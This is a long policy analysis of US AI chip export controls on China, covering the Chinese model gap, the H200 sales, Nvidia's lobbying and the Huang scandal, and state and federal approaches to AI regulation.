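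Epoch AI based the forecast on how many chips Huawei's memory supply could support. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese factories make little of it. About 750,000 of the 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Another 510,000, about a third of the total, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

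The limits on memory and chip-making machines are probably the part of American policy with the clearest effect. China still makes AI chips, but the limits reduce their number and quality. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together, up to 384 in one system against 72 in Nvidia's. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

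### Whether Chinese models have fallen behind

Chinese models trail American ones, though by much less than the difference in compute might suggest. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

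The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found a similar delay by a different method. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. It treated AI models like students and test questions like an exam. In its statistical model, a student with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability:

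**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using the record of which models solved which tasks. It put abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The two models did almost equally well on competition mathematics, but on a test of converting software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%.

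DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two that the developers are unlikely to have trained on. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published test results, which makes a simple error in running the model less likely.

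The case for a smaller gap between US and Chinese AI became stronger in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, had not expected such a model for at least another six months.

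Kimi K3 looked weaker on hacking tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the best recent models. That same month, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

The gap between American and Chinese models may be narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. These estimates cover open models rather than Chinese models specifically, but the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index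 found a 2.7% difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models. That percentage is a poor measure of the lag in time, because two models can get similar scores on an easy test and very different ones on a hard test.

### Why so little compute goes so far

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though China has a seventh of the world's compute, partly because American compute is split among several companies. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10%. DeepSeek had barely 1%. Building a model depends on how much compute a single project can use, so China could partly catch up by concentrating its chips in fewer companies.

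A second reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on answers from a more capable one. A follower can then copy some of the leader's progress without paying for the research behind it. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report about a contract for 32 servers with banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the contract would cover about 256 chips. Renting them might break the rules, but they could not train a model as large as Kimi K3 in a reasonable time.

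Critics of the controls cite these explanations as evidence that clever developers can do without large amounts of compute. Supporters reply that Chinese developers had to distil other models, rent chips abroad and economise because they were short of chips, and that without the controls they might have been level or ahead.

The most direct evidence that chips matter comes from Chinese AI companies' release plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but that without offshore chips it expects to need at least a year. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It fell behind partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, and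 the November rule on remote access could delay the release into 2027.

If each new Moonshot model is *g* months behind the frontier at release and the frontier advances steadily, the company's newest model is on average *g* + 3 months behind with a release every six months and *g* + 6 with a release every 12 months, because each model falls further behind until the next one arrives. The longer wait adds three months to the average gap even if each model is still only *g* months behind at release, and more if having fewer chips also makes the models worse.

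This is a forecast from anonymous sources, and a company that wants Washington to relax a rule has a reason to stress the harm. It also assumes that Moonshot will lose all overseas access, but the rule lets data centres apply for licences. Chinese developers are still finding ways to use computing power more efficiently. On 23 November, Z.AI released a model built on one with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

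### What a delay is worth

The value of seven months depends on what happens during them, and cybersecurity is the strongest example. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the best American models reach software companies months before anyone can download an equally capable open model, the companies have that time to find and fix flaws, though they benefit only if they use it.

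Supporters of controls can also argue that what matters is how much AI a country can run, rather than the gap between the best models. Even with an equally good model, a country with a seventh of the chips can run fewer copies of it, so it can automate less research, serve fewer customers and operate fewer military systems at once. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices in China explain some of that difference, but a shortage of chips probably does too.

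The best reply is that the controls' costs last longer than any delay. American companies lose customers every year, and a Chinese chip industry that grew because of the controls will not shrink if Washington lifts them. There is no agreed way to weigh these costs against seven months of advantage, partly because the benefit depends on unlikely events, such as a war or a major cyberattack, that would make a lead extremely valuable.

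### The case for selling

Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and often makes it run slower. If Chinese developers stay on CUDA, they improve Nvidia's system instead of Huawei's, and Washington keeps a technology it could threaten to withhold. They preferred Nvidia when they had the choice. Chinese companies legally imported roughly one million Nvidia chips in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI.

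Despite that preference, the market is changing rapidly. *The Great Decoupling*, by Park, reports that the investment firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei at around 50%. Sellers blame the controls for this shift, while their opponents blame Beijing, which in 2025 required half the chips in data centres to be Chinese, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that China wants control of every layer of AI and will never again want to rely on foreign powers.

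Each side is partly right, because American cut-offs gave Beijing a good reason to want independence. The dependence argument is also awkward because China's reliance gives Washington leverage only if Washington might stop sales, and the more believable that threat is, the harder Beijing will work to become independent.

Controls have also reduced Chinese developers' reliance on Nvidia less than market shares suggest. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, or uses smuggled ones at home, still writes code in CUDA. ChinaTalk estimates that foreign chips provide about two thirds of Chinese compute, so many developers still use American technology, though the November rule may push some of them to stop.

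One argument is that selling Nvidia chips in China weakens Chinese chip makers, because each one sold there replaces a Huawei chip and leaves Huawei with less money and experience. Lost orders could do lasting damage because chip makers learn by doing. Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

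Huawei's main problem is a shortage of memory, not of customers. Suppose Chinese companies want three million AI chips and Huawei can make 1.5 million. If Nvidia sells one million, Huawei can still sell all its chips, and half a million orders remain unfilled. American sales would reduce Huawei's output only if they exceeded 1.5 million, although smaller sales might lower the price it can charge. McGuire's main argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is that because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, the United States has little reason to loosen the controls.

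Sellers have a stronger argument over the longer term. Chinese memory makers are expanding, and Epoch AI expects that by 2028 memory supply will matter less and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will matter more. Customers will then have more influence over which chip makers survive. Even if Huawei meets its own plans, Epoch AI expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

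### What happened to the H200

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China tested these arguments. By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) puts the limit at 75,000 chips per company, while *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts it at 100,000. Even at the lower limit, the companies could buy about 750,000 chips in all, with more compute than all the AI chips China had legally imported before.

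Hardly any of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Washington kept adding licensed buyers, but Chinese customs would not let the chips in.

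Beijing then relaxed a little. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the first H200s reached the two companies in August, but that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, sources told Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts. If Kessler's account was also accurate, nearly all the stored chips arrived after mid-July. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in the mainland.

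The companies clearly wanted more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $850,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. This supports the sellers' claim that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia when they can get it. But Washington cannot create dependence by itself, because Beijing can refuse the chips. China had already restricted H20 imports in 2025, soon after the United States allowed sales again.

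Beijing also seems to want Nvidia's chips mainly for training. In July, the Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for running models. This division makes economic sense. If Huawei's newest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, which matters most in training. But the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, which often matters more when a model answers users. China would get the chips it most needs and Huawei would keep the business it can handle, so the sales would create little dependence on Nvidia and barely weaken Huawei.

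The H200 case also complicates the argument for the controls. China's chip shortage in 2026 was partly Beijing's choice, so American controls can explain only part of any lag in Chinese models that year. The chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States, and Beijing can now decide when they enter the mainland. They would add the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, or a fifth of China's total compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. Beijing may be delaying to gain bargaining power, to protect Huawei, or because officials disagree about what to do.

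### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that losing the Chinese market was costing the company $35 billion or more a year, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Huang has an interest in giving a high estimate. The figure is for lost revenue, not profit, and assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy that much.

Nvidia may be regaining some of the business with a weaker graphics card that the export rules allow. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards, the RTX Pro 5500, with a total list price above $35 billion. Large buyers rarely pay the list price, and orders do not always lead to deliveries, as with the H200. But if the cards arrive, Nvidia will lose much less than Huang suggested, and China will gain much more compute than the H200 figures alone would indicate.

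The argument that Chinese sales fund American research is weak in Nvidia's case. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the company earned $17.1 billion in China, 13% of its revenue, and spent $12.9 billion on research. It also spent about $34 billion buying back shares, so lack of money was not limiting its research. The next year its revenue grew by about 65%, even though the US government stopped H20 sales to China that spring. When foundries are full, Nvidia can also sell other customers many of the chips that China would have bought.

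The argument is more persuasive for makers of chip-making machines, which depend on China much more. The three largest American makers earned nearly $19 billion there in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. China provided 29% of ASML's revenue and more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's. These figures show how much companies could lose under tighter rules and how much equipment China still gets under the current rules.

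American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value when their Chinese customers became subject to export controls, according to *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The suppliers' profits, bank loans and employment also fell. They dropped some Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and didn't find new partners in the United States or friendly countries. The study doesn't show how much the AI chip rules cost, because it covers many kinds of goods and the fall in share prices reflects what investors feared. It is better evidence than a chief executive's estimate because it compares the affected companies with others.

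### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Comparing the years before and after the controls does not work well either, because Epoch AI's measurements of the gap between US and Chinese models begin in 2023, after the first controls, and the rules have changed almost every year since. Nvidia's H800, which was almost as fast as the H100, was legal in China until October 2023, so the controls had barely restricted developers when many early Chinese models appeared. Developers could also keep using chips they had already bought.

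Comparing China with another region is only slightly more informative. European developers have had access to American chips throughout, but Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek's R1, released that January, scored 139. Access to chips is therefore not enough to build a leading model. But Europe differs from China in talent, funding and the size of its technology companies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well China would have done with more chips.

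The controls also coincided with other changes. American companies spent far more on data centres, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to block distillation, and Beijing itself limited imports. If the gap widens in 2027, any of these could be the reason.

The rule on remote access may be a fairer test, because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. If BIS turns down most of the data centres that need a licence by February 2027, and companies that rented heavily abroad then slow down while those with enough chips at home do not, the most likely cause would be a lack of compute. Distillation could not easily explain the difference, since American efforts to block it affect both groups.

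## How chip makers influence the policy

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and has more to gain or lose from American export controls than any other company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued against the controls in public, before Congress and in private with President Trump. It is hard to tell how much he has changed the policy, because the president often had his own reasons for the decisions that helped Nvidia.

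### What Nvidia has at stake in China

Before the first controls, about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue came from customers with a billing address in China or Hong Kong. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's annual reports. In the last row, the sales to China come from Fortune (2025) and the total comes from NVIDIA (2025).

| Period | Billed to China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
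| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | $26.9 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | $27.0 billion | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | $130.5 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $2.8 billion | $46.7 billion | 6% |

Nvidia's dollar sales to China dipped in the year of the first controls, then nearly tripled over the next two years. China's share of its sales kept falling because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Sales to China fell again after April 2025, when the US government required a licence for the H20. By that autumn Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under licence, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). A year later Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $108 billion without assuming any data-centre compute sales to China.

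Nvidia can prosper without China, but it still has a strong motive to return. In August 2025 Huang estimated that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could offer competitive products there, more than a third of its total revenue the year before.

### How chip makers reach officials

At summits, chip makers meet the people who write the rules. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, appeared at Trump's Washington summit in July 2025. Huang also sat next to Trump at the White House lunch in September 2026, where Nvidia signed the voluntary safety accord.

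Private access probably matters more, because so much of export control depends on official discretion. In March 2026 Trump named Huang and Su to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory panel of outsiders. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that he invited Huang to fly with him to China in May. Trump also said in August 2025 that he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15%.

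Lobbying is better documented, since companies must report their spending on it each quarter. Nvidia reported $4.97 million for 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that criticises corporate influence. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts that at seven times the 2024 level, but well below Amazon ($17.9 million), Alphabet ($13.1 million) or Microsoft ($9.4 million). In the summer of 2026, Nvidia was taking in $4.97 million about every seven minutes. The small sum is weak evidence that Nvidia has little influence, because the company could easily spend more if it thought that would help.

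NVIDIA (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Its disclosure lists the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, the annual defence bill and the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns the use of American chips over a network. The form does not require a company to say whether it supported or opposed a bill. Nvidia's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and two other White House offices. Four of its five lobbyists on trade had worked in government, one as legislative director for Michael McCaul, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

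Neither Huang nor Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, is among the five. The law counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client, so a chief executive can see the president often without appearing on the form. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Teter spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

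Trade associations let companies share the cost of lobbying and present their views as those of the industry. Teter has long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, and CBS News says he helped direct a campaign there of nearly $10.5 million to preserve sales to China. That total is doubtful, because Nvidia's $4.97 million and the association's $1.82 million for 2025 add up to only $6.8 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the other $3.7 million in the filings. CBS News may have counted a longer period or other groups. The $6.8 million also covers lobbying on energy, research and factory subsidies.

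Companies can also offer politicians investments to announce. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. On 14 April Nvidia announced that it and its partners would build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. Officials told the company the same day that the licence requirement would last indefinitely, so if Nvidia hoped the promise would bring quick relief, it did not.

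Technical advice is the least visible way chip makers influence policy, and perhaps the hardest for officials to do without. BIS has advisory committees with industry members and invites comments on its rules. Officials need this help because a chip's designers know best how easily they could redesign it to fit under a limit, but those designers would also profit from a badly placed limit. The ceiling that BIS set in January 2026 for easier review of sales to China is just above the score of AMD's MI325X, though there is no public evidence that AMD asked for it.

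### What Nvidia wants

**Sales to China.** Huang argues that export controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips and shut American companies out. In December 2026 he told senators that older American chips should be free to compete abroad where the government permits it. Katie Britt, a Republican, called that "totally unacceptable". But Ro Khanna, a Democrat, also wants to sell China chips less powerful than the best ones, NOTUS reports. He represents Santa Clara, where Nvidia has its headquarters, so, like Huang, he isn't neutral.

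Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was promoting sovereign AI to governments by February 2024, when he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to produce its own intelligence. In August 2025 Nvidia expected more than $20 billion of revenue that year from sovereign AI, more than it had ever earned in China in a single year.

A chip maker gains from sovereign AI partly because separate data centres need more chips than shared ones. Suppose two countries each need 100 chips at their busiest hour and 40 at other times, and their busy hours differ. Together they need 140 chips if they rent from the same cloud company, but 200 if each builds its own data centre. Sovereign buyers also make Nvidia less dependent on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips.

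These interests explain why Nvidia fought the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which set national quotas. Ned Finkle, who signs the company's lobbying reports, called the rule "misguided" in January 2025.

**Chip tracking.** In August 2025 Nvidia campaigned against proposals such as the location checks in the Chip Security Act, arguing that a built-in "kill switch" or back door would give hackers a way in. That is a good objection to a remote off switch but a weaker one to a location check, which need not let anyone control the chip. Nvidia also had a commercial worry, because Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door.

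Nvidia has since built its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Huang told senators about it in December 2026 but added that some customers and countries might not accept it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A voluntary tool can help honest data centres show where their chips are, but it does much less against smugglers, who have good reason to refuse it.

In 2025 Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China. The company said it never deprives American customers to supply others. If so, the act would have affected it little, so its strong opposition is a little hard to explain, although any such rule brings paperwork and delay. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a similar condition into its rule for H200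 licences.

### Companies that want something else

AMD's interests largely match Nvidia's. Like Nvidia, it has paid for the right to sell weakened chips in China, where it earned about 24% of its 2024 revenue, much of it from ordinary processors. AMD spent less on registered lobbyists in 2025 than a society of songwriters did, according to Bloomberg Government, but it can gain from Nvidia's campaign without paying for one as large.

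Makers of chip-making machines are divided by nationality. An American manufacturer that loses Chinese orders to foreign competitors may want the MATCH Act's pressure on allies, even if it dislikes export controls in general. That pressure would hurt the Dutch company ASML.

Cloud companies buy chips, so they favour rules that keep supply at home but oppose rules that stop them building data centres abroad. Microsoft criticised the diffusion rule because it put friendly countries in a second tier. But Amazon and Microsoft reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

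Some AI developers want tighter controls, and Anthropic is the most outspoken of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic presents controls as a matter of national security and safety, but it would also benefit commercially, because its Chinese rivals would have less compute and everyone else would have more chips. It would lose few customers because it has refused to serve Chinese-owned companies since 2025. Anthropic's conflict with Nvidia has limits, since it needs Nvidia's chips and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it.

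AI developers have been catching up with Nvidia in lobbying. Four years ago, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to the campaign group Issue One. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls among its main issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Sources disagree on whether Anthropic now spends more than Nvidia on lobbying. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did in the second quarter, when OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million. But *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the three companies spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 22% from the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, which leaves roughly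 $3 million for Nvidia, more than Anthropic spent. The two counts probably treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. On either count, officials are hearing well-funded arguments from both sides.

### The controversy of November 2026

On 8 November 2026 Huang admitted to an affair. Press reports identified the woman as a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. He resigned on 12 November. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring him back, after what Nvidia's announcement called "input from senior levels of the United States government". The company kept its outside investigation open and set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

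Nobody has publicly shown that the affair influenced American policy. US officials suspect the woman of spying for China, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (2026). Huang told lawmakers that he did not believe she was a spy, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). On 3 December a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Congress and Nvidia's board are still investigating.

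Huang, the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing on 3 December, said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) notes that he had previously sounded certain this was not happening. Huang said the smuggling took place further down the supply chain, after computer makers had built the chips into servers, and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to anyone who diverted them. That is possible, but Nvidia's admission that it can't see where its chips end up is also an argument for tracking them.

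Huang also disclosed that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice-President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The White House evidently influences Nvidia too, since it took an interest in who should run the company. McCaul, whose former legislative director lobbies for Nvidia, said that Trump's push to reinstate Huang was itself a national security risk.

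The scandal gave supporters of tighter limits an opening. On the day Huang resigned, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, urged Congress to put export controls into the year-end defence bill, in the committee's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). The three chip bills reached the House's final text within a month. Senators had been planning since July to include them, so the scandal probably only sped them up and made them harder to oppose.

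The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and how the administration licensed them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

### Whether chip makers drive the policy

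If chip makers drove American policy, their record would look better than it does.

| Date | Decision | Result for Nvidia | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and 2023 | First controls, then tighter ones | Against | Both parties' fear of China's military |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Against | Concern about its fast memory; the tariff war |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | For | Complaints from allies and cloud companies; a new president |
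| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | For | American need for Chinese rare-earth magnets |
| November 2025 | Trump rules out selling Nvidia's best chips to China | Against | Wish to keep the best chips at home |
| December 2025 | H200 approved for China | For | Trade truce with Beijing; a 25% payment |
| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act left out of the defence bill | For | White House opposition |
| January 2026 | Conditions on H200 licences | Mixed | Worry about American supply |
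| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Against | Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad |
| December 2026 | Chip bills in the House's defence bill | Against, so far | Long-standing support in both parties |

Nvidia has done well when Trump made the decision personally and badly when Congress or security officials did. This may be because access to the president matters most, or because Trump already wanted to sell, whether for revenue or for a deal with Beijing, and Huang had little persuading to do.

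Huang's access to Trump can't by itself explain the government's decisions on the H20. He dined at Trump's Florida club shortly before the government blocked the chip in April 2025, and he met Trump shortly before it relented in July. The trade war had changed by then. China had restricted exports of the magnets that American factories need, and Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal to get them back. Huang's persuasion may still have mattered, for example by making the H20 seem a minor concession.

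Personal financial interests are another possible explanation. Stanciuc reports that the New York Times found a dozen ties between Trump's family and Nvidia, but these ties do not show that anyone did the company a favour. NOTUS reports that many members of Congress own Nvidia shares, yet the company has had its worst results there.

The remote access rule, which BIS did not write, took effect while Huang was out of his job. The White House may have wanted the rule drafted outside the department where Nvidia had its closest contacts, though no official has said so. Work on a rule that long also probably began before the scandal broke.

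Chip makers seem to have more influence on the details of policy than on its direction. They can suggest which chip to approve and on what terms, and give the president a reason for a decision he is inclined to make. They have not stopped the controls from spreading to more products, countries and uses. Even when Washington agreed to sales, they could not secure the Chinese market, because Beijing then held most of the H200s in Hong Kong.

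### When an interested party is right

Nvidia would say that export controls help Huawei whether or not they did, so its claim alone isn't evidence either way. The same is true of Anthropic's warnings about Chinese access to chips. But both companies also give reasons, which other people can check.

Nvidia says Chinese developers prefer its chips, and the high prices they pay for them on the grey market suggest that they do. But its assurances about smuggling did not hold up. In spring 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and in shipments of live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". Anthropic stood to gain from alarm about smuggling, but smuggling was a real problem, as Huang has now acknowledged. His admission deserves more weight than his earlier denials because it hurt his case.

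Companies with a stake in the outcome also have information that officials need. Nvidia can say more precisely than anyone else how a slower memory system would affect one of its chips. The company mentioning only the facts that help its case is a bigger danger than it lying. An opponent with its own engineers can supply many of the missing facts, which is one advantage of having AI developers and chip makers on opposite sides.

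When chip makers and AI developers want the same policy, neither has a reason to point out its costs. Both gain from faster building permits and public money for data centres, so officials have to look elsewhere for criticism of those measures.

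## How governments keep AI regulation light

The US government regulates exports of AI chips heavily but, like several other governments, prefers light regulation of AI models. Governments keep regulation light mainly by repealing their predecessors' rules, overriding state laws, postponing rules that have not yet taken effect, or accepting voluntary commitments instead of imposing legal requirements.

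| Method | Who can use it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A president for an executive order; a legislature for a law | Immediate, but a successor can restore the rule | Biden's order on AI safety, repealed in January 2025 |
| Pre-emption | Congress; a president can only put pressure on states | Strong as a law, weak as an order | Trump's order of December 2025 |
| Postponement | The legislature that passed the rule | Companies owe nothing until the new date | The EU's duties for high-risk AI |
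| Voluntary commitments | Any government and any willing company | None of their own | The White House accord of September 2026 |

### Repealing Biden's order

President Biden's October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* was the closest the United States had come to national rules for frontier models. It consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry. A company had to notify the Commerce Department if it was training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it had to share the results of its safety tests. Running at full speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take nearly four months to do that many operations.

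Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to find and undo anything agencies had done under it that held back AI development. There was little to undo, as the Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have made developers report every quarter but had not finalised it.

Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI removed less regulation than either side tended to suggest. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, described Biden's approach as already light because it relied heavily on voluntary commitments. No American developer had needed permission to release a model. The repeal mainly shows how easily a president can undo an executive order. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and a later president could repeal Trump's orders on AI just as easily.

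### Overriding the states

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so the binding rules for developers come from the states. Companies complain that they may have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Congress could solve that problem with a single law that overrides state rules, but at least two attempts to pass one have failed.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern money. Senators therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million of broadband funding. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors and state attorneys general had joined Democrats in opposing the ban, partly because it threatened state laws that protect children online.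 Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and gave up in December.

Both attempts were weak because Congress had no federal standard to replace the state laws. Many members who would accept one national rule instead of 50 state rules would not accept having no rule.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one works indirectly. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states on grounds such as unlawful interference with interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considers too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. In the same order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider federal standards that might override state ones.

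Each of these routes has a legal obstacle. Judges decide whether a state law is valid, Congress sets the conditions on federal money, and a regulator can override states only where Congress has given it the power. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage state legislators, particularly in small states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on frontier models anyway about a week later, though she had first negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's.

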